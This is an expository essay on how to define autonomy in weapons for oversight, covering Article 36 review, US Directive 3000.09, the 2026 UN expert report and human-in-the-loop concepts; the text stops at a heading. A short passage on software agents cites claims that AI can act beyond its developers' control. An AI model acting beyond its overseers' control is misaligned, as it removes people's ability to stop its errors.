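# Criteria for deciding which AI systems count as autonomous for weapons-style oversight

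## What weapons-style oversight is, and why it needs a definition of autonomy

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that picks out and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on or released it. A standard example is a drone that circles over an area until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives on the radar. The person who launched the drone chose the area and the kind of target, but did not choose that particular radar or the moment of the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which assists victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

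Weapons-style oversight means the duties and limits that governments place, or propose to place, on autonomous weapons: legal review before use, senior approval, testing, bans on some types, limits on use, required human judgement, and a means of switching the weapon off. No single law contains them all. Legal review comes from a 1977 treaty. Senior approval comes from a 2012 US defense department policy, one of the first national policies on autonomy in weapons. Much of the rest appears in a September 2026 report by the Group of Governmental Experts, a body of state delegations that meets in Geneva under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The report is not yet binding.

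### The duties

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, usually through military lawyers who examine the design, test data and intended use, and no outside body checks the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its new weapons under its own policy. Article 36 covers every new weapon, autonomous or not, but autonomy makes the review harder. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can assume that a soldier will choose each target. If the weapon is autonomous, the lawyer has to judge in advance whether it will select targets lawfully in places where nobody has yet decided to use it.

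Senior approval takes place within a ministry. The US defense department's 2012 Directive 3000.09 required designated senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development began and again before forces fielded them. This takes the decision away from the office building the weapon, which wants to see it finished.

Oversight also involves testing. The expert group circulated a draft of its report in July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required tests in realistic and varied operating conditions, and evidence that the functions which identify, select and engage a target are adequately predictable and reliable. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little control over it, and the ICRC called these requirements essential to meaningful human control.

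Some weapons might be unacceptable however carefully a state reviewed and tested them, and the proposal is to ban these. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe growing support for a two-tier scheme. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict, which among other things forbids attacks on civilians) and would put limits and requirements on all other autonomous weapons. States still disagree about which weapons to prohibit. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict. The July draft went some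 way towards the second ban by prohibiting use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires.

Limits on use apply to the weapons that remain legal. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official conference documents, lists the measures in the September report, under which states should suitably restrict an operation's scale, types of target, duration and geographical area. These restrictions make up for the missing human choice. A commander can predict fairly well what a weapon will meet in half an hour over ten square kilometres of open sea, but can predict very little about what it will meet in a week over a city. The ICRC would go further and confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its counter-example is a bus that carried soldiers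 in the morning but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

States have argued more about human judgement and control than about any other duty. In 2025 many of them settled on the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", on the view that the amount of control a weapon needs depends on where and how forces use it. They did not agree on whether existing law requires that control. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law already does so implicitly. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States answered that control and judgement are useful guidance for obeying the law but not part of existing law. The difference matters in practice because a state can drop guidance when it becomes inconvenient.

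The last duty in the September report is deactivation, which means that states should be able to stop or disable the weapon as far as this is feasible. The feasibility condition allows many exceptions, since a weapon deep under water or in an area of radio jamming may be unable to receive an order to stop. The report also includes the rule that responsibility for the use of a weapon cannot be transferred to a machine.

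### Two ways for a definition to go wrong

Most of these duties apply only to autonomous weapons, so applying them requires a definition of autonomy. A system is usually considered autonomous for a task if, once activated, it can sense, decide and act without needing a human step in between. Any such definition can wrongly include some systems and wrongly exclude others.

The criterion can cover too much. A household thermostat counts as autonomous because it measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns on the boiler without anyone intervening, yet it doesn't need senior government approval. This does no harm in weapons policy, where the rules apply only to weapons, but the same problem arises among weapons too. In 2025, diplomats disagreed over whether the definition should include identifying possible targets as well as selecting and engaging one. India, Japan and Singapore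 wanted to include identification, warning that without it the definition could cover weapons such as guided missiles, which they regard as outside the group's mandate. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the definition too narrow.

A criterion can also cover too few systems. Suppose a weapon finds a target by itself and then waits for an operator to press a key. The operator has four seconds to decide and only a coloured box on a screen to go on. A criterion that excludes any weapon needing a human step would not count this one as autonomous, so the duties that depend on autonomy would not apply. Yet the operator adds almost nothing to the decision, and the weapon will strike nearly the same people as it would without the key press.

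A single word can create the same kind of gap. The expert group's mandate covers *lethal* autonomous weapons, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the adjective. Most other states wanted to remove it, arguing that lethality is an effect of how someone uses a weapon, not a property of the weapon itself, and that the word could open a loophole for systems that injure people or wreck objects. As a compromise, the group considered adding a sentence to clarify that a weapon is not excluded from the definition merely because it can be used without killing anyone.

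A definition that catches too much causes delay and paperwork, and the people affected complain. If it catches far too much, states with advanced weapons refuse to sign. When a definition catches too little, the people who benefit don't complain. Designers can also avoid oversight by adding a key press, which costs far less than a testing programme or a second round of approval. This is a reason to worry somewhat more about missing a system with a token human step than about including a thermostat, at least where the builder of a system also decides how to classify it.

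Bruun and colleagues attribute the disputes over single words to states' interests in which of these weapons a future instrument would exclude. They also note that policymakers have paid growing attention to military AI in general since 2023, whereas earlier discussion focused almost entirely on autonomous weapons. A definition based on the absence of human intervention excludes some military AI, such as software that recommends targets to a person.

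### Where the rules stand

The CCW dates from 1981 and has 128 parties. They extend it by adding protocols, each of which covers one type of weapon and binds only the states that join it. Its best-known success is a 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them; 111 states had joined it by May 2026. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice a single objection blocks a decision.

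Talks on autonomous weapons began as informal meetings after a 2013 decision by the CCW parties. The Group of Governmental Experts has led the work since 2017. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of an agreement that might or might not be binding. The group met for thirty days in all, under the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system, roughly, as a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening.

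The need for consensus weakened the report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's delegate complaining that a few delegations had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The ICRC similarly complained that the group could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict and mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. It noted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text. Russia welcomed the report. Its delegate told the same meeting that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

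The report then went to the Review Conference, a meeting of all CCW parties, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The United States had proposed beforehand a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could easily revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol, with a draft ready in 2027. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, cited by the legal news service Jurist, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. At the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, a committee had voted 163 to 5 on 29 October, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

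The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November and ended in a compromise. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, announced that the parties had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument". He explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had accepted "elaborate" instead. 日本時事新聞 reports that the adopted final document gives the experts two years to produce an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states should carry them out. The experts must also recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report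 to the CCW parties in 2028.

This goes further than the 2023 mandate, since the experts now have to write the instrument itself. It is much less clear whether it will lead to binding law, because the 2028 recommendation also needs consensus and either the United States or Russia could block it alone. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

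The conference also endorsed the contents of the September report, including paragraph 25. The parties have therefore accepted a description of autonomous weapons before agreeing on any new legal duty that would depend on it. This order is awkward because a state that does not yet know what duties will follow from the definition has good reason to keep the wording narrow.

### Software agents

A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that reads its surroundings, plans, and acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a trading interface. The model receives a goal and a description of the current situation and chooses an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. The person who sets up the agent decides which actions, if any, need human approval. If none do, the agent senses,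 decides and acts without a human step, as an autonomous weapon does, and with the wrong access it could damage a computer network or a market before anyone noticed. The ICRC made a connection in November 2026, when its renewed call for a treaty cited signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users. Weapons policy is also one of the few fields in which governments have spent more than a decade trying to tie concrete duties to a definition of autonomy, so it is reasonable to ask whether the same line could be drawn for software agents. However, the existing rules rely on the word "weapon" to exclude many other automated systems. Without that word, a criterion based on sensing, deciding and acting without a human step would cover a thermostat as well as an agent that controls a power station.

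## The criterion: sensing, deciding and acting without a human step

The cycle criterion is the rule that a system is autonomous for a task if, once activated, it can sense, decide and act without a human step in between.

In this criterion, "once activated" means from the moment a person switches the system on or releases it, so earlier work such as designing it or choosing where to send it does not count as a human step. "Without needing" allows a person to watch the machine and hold a stop button, as long as the machine would carry on if the person did nothing. "Decide" sets a very low bar and does not require thought. A landmine meets the criterion by following a single rule, which Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) describe in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute: if the weight on it lies between two set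 values, detonate.

### From Boyd's loop to the robot

The vocabulary comes from air combat. John Boyd was a US Air Force pilot who wrote the first manual on jet air combat. Air University Press published his briefings on strategy as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). His best-known idea is that a fighter pilot observes the situation, orients himself by interpreting it, decides what to do and acts, then starts again because the situation has changed. The pilot who goes through this observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop faster and more accurately than his opponent gains the advantage.

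Boyd seems to have meant something less tidy. Chet Richards turned Boyd's pencil sketch of the loop into a computer graphic in 1995. In *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Slightly East of New, 2025), he found the phrase "OODA loop" standing alone on only five of Boyd's 319 earlier slides, and no definition on any of them. When Boyd finally drew the loop, he wanted to explain how people build a stock of practised responses that they can use without stopping to think.

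Later writers took the four steps from Boyd's theory of how one person outpaces another and used them to describe a person's role alongside a machine. The lawyers Marra and McNeil (2013) point out in *Understanding "the Loop"* that people mean Boyd's loop when they argue over whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop of a drone. They concede that the diagram simplifies a great deal, because the stages overlap in time and feed back into each other. This matters for the criterion, since "a human step in between" suggests a clear gap between stages where a person could intervene.

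Robotics had a similar scheme. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), until about 1985 most researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into three parts. The first turned sensor readings into a model of the world, the second used the model and a goal to make a plan, and the third carried out the plan. Information flowed only in that order. This sense-plan-act design worked badly outside the laboratory because planning took so long that the world could change before the robot moved, and one unexpected result could make every later step inappropriate. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop after a wrong turn.

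In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed a robot design without plans, in which layers of simple circuits connect the sensors to the motors. Later robots combined such fast reflexes with a slow planner and a third component to link the two. A robot built purely on reflexes has no separate moment of decision at which a person could step in. The criterion still applies to it, because the criterion requires only that the machine get from sensor reading to action without outside input, however it works inside. Three decades after sense-plan-act stopped dominating robotics, Boulanin and Verbruggen still find the same three capabilities (sense, decide, act) behind every autonomous function in a physical machine.

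### Three classes of human control

Paul Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sorts machines by what a person can do while the machine runs (*Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, 2015). A semi-autonomous machine (human in the loop) performs a function, then waits for a person before it continues. A human-supervised machine (human on the loop) keeps going by itself while a person watches and can step in. A fully autonomous machine (human out of the loop) runs by itself, and a person cannot intervene.

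Under the cycle criterion, a machine is autonomous if it can sense, decide and act without waiting for a person, even if a person can interrupt it. This includes supervised and fully autonomous machines, both of which the US directive also counts as autonomous. Semi-autonomous machines are excluded because they need a human step.

Switching modes can change the class of some weapons. The American Aegis system, which defends ships, and the land-based Patriot missile defence system both have modes in which a person authorises each shot. According to Scharre's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, both also have wartime modes in which they fire at anything that matches set parameters unless someone stops them. It therefore makes more sense to classify each mode of a weapon than the weapon as a whole.

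### The intervention window

A supervisor can stop a machine's wrong action only if the intervention window is long enough. This window runs from the moment a person could notice the action to the moment its effect can no longer be stopped. It must be longer than the person needs to notice the problem, understand it and respond. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake. These controls are a useful safeguard if the car is moving slowly and the driver is attentive. At highway speed in dense traffic, with an inattentive driver, Scharre calls them "merely the illusion of control".

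In a hypothetical example, a ship's defensive gun fires automatically at incoming missiles unless an operator presses a stop button. The ship's radar first detects an object 5 kilometres away, and the operator needs 10 seconds to judge whether it is an enemy missile.

- At 300 metres per second, the object covers the 5 kilometres in 16.7 seconds. The operator finishes judging with 6.7 seconds left in which to stop the gun.
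- At 900 metres per second, the object arrives after 5.6 seconds, which is 4.4 seconds before the operator has reached a judgement.

The gun, the software, the button and the operator are the same in both cases, but the operator can supervise the gun in the first and has too little time to intervene in the second. The time windows given for both cases are slightly too long, because the gun has to fire before the missile arrives. If it opens fire when the missile is 1 kilometre away, the operator has 13.3 seconds in the slow case and 4.4 in the fast one, which doesn't change the conclusion about either case.

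Scharre's classification of the gun therefore depends on more than its design. A radar with a range of 9 kilometres would give the operator 10 seconds even against the faster missile, just enough to reach a judgement, while a tired operator who needed 20 seconds would be too late against either. The cycle criterion counts the gun as autonomous in both cases, because the gun never needs the operator. A lawyer can apply this criterion without knowing how fast the enemy's missiles fly, but it doesn't distinguish an operator who can prevent a mistake from one who can only watch it happen.

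Requiring approval for each shot wouldn't help against the fast missile, because the approval would come after the impact. This is why armed forces buy systems that can fire without it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons for attacks that leave a human too little time to respond. Scharre considers these weapons supervised because a human can shut the system down before it does more damage, even though they may be unable to prevent the first wrong shot, or even to know that something is wrong until it happens. If objects approach the ship one minute apart, an operator who is too late to stop a mistaken shot at the first has most of a minute to prevent one at the second.

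The ten-second figure in the example also depends on the operator understanding the machine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, automatic safety systems and staff had all reacted within 13 seconds of the first fault. But Scharre recounts that the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They were watching the whole time, but the indicators that should have alerted them had failed or were out of sight.

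Military uses of AI tend to shorten the time a person has to intervene. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that AI offers real advantages if it lets a force complete Boyd's loop faster than its enemy. But a faster loop also leaves less time to correct a mistake. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* treats time as a separate factor in human control, and argues that people question a machine's output less as the time to decide shrinks.

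### Three meanings of one word

Much of the confusion about autonomy arises because people use the word for three different things. Scharre distinguishes the machine's relation to its human controller, the machine's complexity, and the task it performs. Each can vary independently.

When most people call a robot autonomous, they are thinking of its complexity. Engineers often call a toaster or a tripwire automatic and a programmable thermostat automated, and keep "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves. Scharre notes that these categories have no clear boundaries and that people can disagree about any given machine. Some governments have nevertheless defined autonomy by complexity. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote a 2017 British definition that requires an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", a requirement that would exclude a mine that kills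 whoever steps on it.

A system's complexity is a poor guide to whether a human controls it. A mine is extremely simple and acts with no person in the loop. A highly intelligent system may still wait for approval, as Scharre told UN delegates in a statement published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015). A rule based on complexity would cover the intelligent system but exempt the mine.

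A machine's task shows how much is at stake, but not whether a person takes part. Scharre compares a mine with a toaster. Both use simple mechanical switches and run without a person once someone has set them, but the toaster is harmless because of what it does. The cycle criterion therefore classifies systems only by the relation between human and machine.

A system's autonomy can only be judged one task at a time. A self-driving car steers, brakes and changes lanes without help, so it is autonomous for driving. But its passenger still chooses the destination, and perhaps the route, so the car is not autonomous for deciding where to go. People who disagree about whether the car is autonomous may agree on all the facts but have different tasks in mind.

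Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on which of its tasks are considered. Scharre lists about a dozen tasks involved in an attack, including finding and tracking possible targets, choosing one, timing the shot, steering towards the target and detonating. Homing torpedoes have steered themselves since the Second World War, and a cruise missile flies itself to a target that a person has chosen. If steering were the task that counted, most modern missiles would be autonomous weapons. Scharre, like the Red Cross and the Pentagon, focuses on selecting and engaging specific targets. That choice is a judgement about which tasks matter most, and it cannot be derived from the criterion.

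### Degrees instead of a line

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. The standard reference, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), aims to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Its model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Marra and McNeil observe that these stages correspond to Boyd's loop. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For choosing and acting, the model uses a ten-level scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank.

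| Level | What the computer does | Does it need a person before it acts? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Yes |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Yes |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Yes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Yes |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | No |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | No |
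| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | No |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | No |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | No |

The cycle criterion divides this scale once, between levels 5 and 6. It groups a machine that allows a veto with one that ignores people altogether, and a computer that does everything except press the button with one that gives no help at all. Software that recommends targets may do nearly all the work of the first three stages and still fall outside the criterion.

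A scale of levels carries more information than a yes-or-no criterion, but a legal duty either applies or doesn't, so someone would still have to choose the level at which it starts. Legislators could attach heavier duties to higher levels, but then manufacturers would argue about whether a product was at level 7 or level 8. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving up levels of autonomy altogether. Jamieson and Skraaning, two specialists in how people work with automation, agree with earlier criticism that models based on levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems, which leaves a gap between prediction and observation.

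Neither approach accounts very well for how much time the operator has to act. An operator with four seconds to press a key and one with an hour are both at level 5.

### The argument for the criterion

The usual argument that oversight should apply when a human step is missing, rather than depend on, say, the size of the warhead, is based on two factual claims. The first is that judgement enters at the human step, and the second is that errors repeat at machine speed without it.

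The standard illustration of the first claim is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when an automatic warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm. Scharre comments that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues more generally that AI cannot reliably replace people in making sense of a situation.

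The best objection to this criterion is that people exercise judgement much earlier. The preface to *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, describes how people in the alliance's targeting process decide legal, ethical and operational questions before any system goes into action. The Defense Science Board went further and wrote that "all systems are supervised by humans to some degree". On this view, a commander who has chosen the area, the type of target and the hour of an attack has already exercised judgement, and a further human approval adds little.

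This serious objection shows that the first claim is too strong if it means that all judgement enters at the final step. But when people decide in advance, they decide for kinds of situation, and they can only plan for the kinds they think of. The designers of the Soviet system had not planned for that reflection. How much a late human step adds therefore depends on how well people can predict what the machine will meet, and on whether the person at that step uses the chance to judge, since they may approve without considering the case.

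The second claim concerns damage potential, Scharre's measure of the harm a failing system could cause before a person corrects it. Damage potential rises with the danger of the task, the system's speed, the ammunition it carries, the area it can reach and the delay before anyone steps in. Identical machines also share faults, so a fleet running the same software could make the same mistake all at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

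During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, in only 11 engagements. People were in the loop both times, so the human step did not prevent these errors. Scharre argues that it did prevent many more, because the operators realised something was wrong and regained control. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed its radar. This suggests that at least one of the problems could easily have recurred. We can only guess what a Patriot would have done if nobody had been able to stop it.

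However, some autonomous weapons can make only one mistake. A munition that destroys itself when it hits a target cannot attack a second one, and its operators can decide not to launch another munition. Scharre acknowledges this, although a hundred such munitions already in the air with the same flaw could make a hundred mistakes. The second claim also fits the criterion rather loosely. If the danger is that errors repeat, a person who can stop the machine after its first error removes much of that danger, whether or not the machine waited for approval. That would be a reason to distinguish supervised systems from fully autonomous ones, but the criterion groups them together. The main defence of grouping them is that supervision is easy to promise and, as the example of the gun shows, may fail as soon as a faster missile appears.

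Whether these claims justify a rule about oversight is also disputed. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommended that the UN talks shift their focus from process, such as human control, to outcomes, especially reducing attacks on the wrong targets. If an autonomous weapon hit fewer civilians than soldiers do, it would seem perverse to restrict it more than them. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects to the "in the loop" requirement for a different reason and argues for meaningful human control of military AI instead.

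The CNA argument is right that outcomes matter most in the end, but a government has to decide whether to field a weapon before it knows them. Testing can predict them only in part. Scharre cites studies in which very rigorous checking reduced software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at that rate it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody could test every combination of circumstances to find the others. Officials can usually tell from a weapon's design whether it needs a human step, long before there is a record of its mistakes. The objection from outcomes has more force against a ban, which would rule out safer weapons along with dangerous ones. A government would use legal review and testing to tell them apart.

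## How US policy and the 2026 UN text word the criterion

Two official texts state the cycle criterion in words that officials have to apply. Since 2012, US Directive 3000.09 has determined which American weapons need approval from senior officials. The newer text is paragraph 25 of the UN expert group's report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The Review Conference endorsed it in November 2026, but no legal duty depends on it yet. Both texts describe a weapon that can choose and attack a target without a person's help once someone has activated it. They differ on weapons that could act alone but normally wait for a person.

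### Directive 3000.09

The US defense department issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version on 25 January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary's current title) 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version.

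Congress may also write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee finished a draft defense bill on 10 June that would do this. The bill would also require ways for an operator to stop a weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. It was still pending on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong safeguards in it. A statute would be harder to undo than the directive, which the department can rewrite at any time.

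The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines three terms:

- An autonomous weapon system can, after activation, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
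- A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Supervised weapons, such as a ship's gun that fires on its own at incoming missiles, are therefore a type of autonomous weapon. Under the definition of supervision, a stop button alone isn't enough, because the operator must be able to end the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the operator has too little time to do that, the weapon is still autonomous but arguably no longer supervised.

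The 2012 version used the term "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision dropped the word "human". The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so the change does not allow a program to do the operator's job.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, provided an operator decides which targets to attack. The operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is not such a group, so a weapon that an operator sends to attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

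Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, tests this line on a drone swarm. A brigade launches the swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. Tan finds it unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks. If it may, the drones must themselves identify which tanks in the area belonged to the formation, which is hard to distinguish from selecting targets.

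The definitions also overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets alone, but it is semi-autonomous if the department *intends* it to attack only what an operator has chosen. Tan's example of a weapon that fits both definitions is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The directive exempts such a weapon from senior review as semi-autonomous unless the department intends it to work autonomously in at least one mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode.

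### Who reviews which weapons

Many of the duties in the US directive cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so less depends on the word "autonomous" than one might expect. Both kinds need realistic testing, a legal review and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Both must also let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has no formal definition. Tan recounts that the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how forces use a weapon.

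A weapon classified as autonomous also needs the senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. It needs a second approval before forces field it, and for that one the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask the operator for more input. Before fielding, they also want proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the environment or the set of targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military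 need. Human Rights Watch has urged the department to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent.

Four classes of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons without any mode intended for autonomous use
- supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, as long as they fire only at objects
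- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for which the Department of Defense gave some forms of electronic attack as an example in 2012

The second exemption covers the ship's gun. The justification is that the crew could die if the gun had to wait for a person, and that its targets are missiles or drones. The third exemption, added in 2023, has a weaker justification because there is no crew aboard to save. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare analyst, told Breaking Defense that it had become easier to develop an armed robot dog, because a robot that defends itself against equipment can skip the review.

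These exemptions depend on use, so the same hardware can be exempt for one purpose and not for another. A supervised gun that defends a ship against missiles is exempt, but it needs senior approval if the navy wants it to select people as targets. Regional commanders must get that approval before moving a weapon from an exempt use to one that needs review.

The directive exempts some things, including unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities and mines. A landmine easily satisfies the cycle criterion, so the department had to exclude mines by name. I think listing exemptions is better than narrowing the definition until it no longer covers the unwanted cases, because readers can see and dispute each exemption, and the department's acquisition rules must require a program to document why its weapon qualifies for one.

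### The wording of paragraph 25

Most of the wording of paragraph 25 changed in the last nine months of the talks. The table compares the GGE on LAWS's draft, *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), with the final text, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system consists of | a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" |
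| Ability | "can" | "is capable of" |
| Functions | "identify, select, and engage a target" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Deadly effect | not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Missing human step | no intervention "by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | no intervention "by a human being operating the system" |

Three sub-paragraphs follow the main sentence. Sub-paragraph (a) deals with people who set the targets in advance, (b) deals with uses that kill nobody, and (c) allows for later changes. In August 2026 the ICRC called the draft paragraph "workable and principled" and warned states not to reduce its scope. Several of the changes to the draft came after that, in the final week.

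### Components "operating together"

Modern weapons often depend on equipment elsewhere. A drone may spot a vehicle, a server in another country may classify it, and a missile battery may fire at it. Paragraph 25 therefore has to specify which of these components are part of the autonomous weapon.

The Chair's drafts referred to an "integrated combination" in November 2024 and to functional integration by December 2025. Sari explains that under the later wording, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station fell outside the definition.

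The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that, in the debate of 31 August, South Korea supported a US proposal to change the wording to components "whose integrative functions enable the system to" carry out the attack. South Korea saw this as only a clarification. Germany and Colombia were flexible, and New Zealand's delegate said what mattered was that the parts "operate together" to identify, select and engage. The final wording is very close to that remark. The Chair told delegations that it had the same meaning as the old wording and merely avoided a term they understood in different ways.

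Sari doubts this. Engineers deliberately integrate a launcher with its missile, but components can also work together much more loosely. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, a different sensor may find the target each time and a different computer may confirm it, so nobody can list the parts of the autonomous weapon in advance. Sari adds that the word "capable" makes the problem larger. Read literally, it could make a sensor part of a weapon merely because the sensor might someday contribute to an attack. The sensor's owner might then have to put it through the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons, and Sari finds it unclear whether the experts intended that.

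On a narrower reading, "capable" applies to the combination and not to each component, so a radar that has never sent data to an autonomous weapon need not count as part of one. But this reading doesn't help a lawyer who must finish reviewing the system before anyone uses it, because the combination may not exist until the day of the attack.

The looser wording has the advantage of treating a sensor, a program and a launcher as one weapon when they operate together. Under the old text, a state could have divided an autonomous weapon into these parts and argued that none of them needed the others to work. Closing that gap probably justifies some uncertainty about weather stations, although a future instrument could reduce the uncertainty by requiring a component to take part in at least one of the three critical functions: identifying, selecting or engaging a target.

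### Capability against purpose

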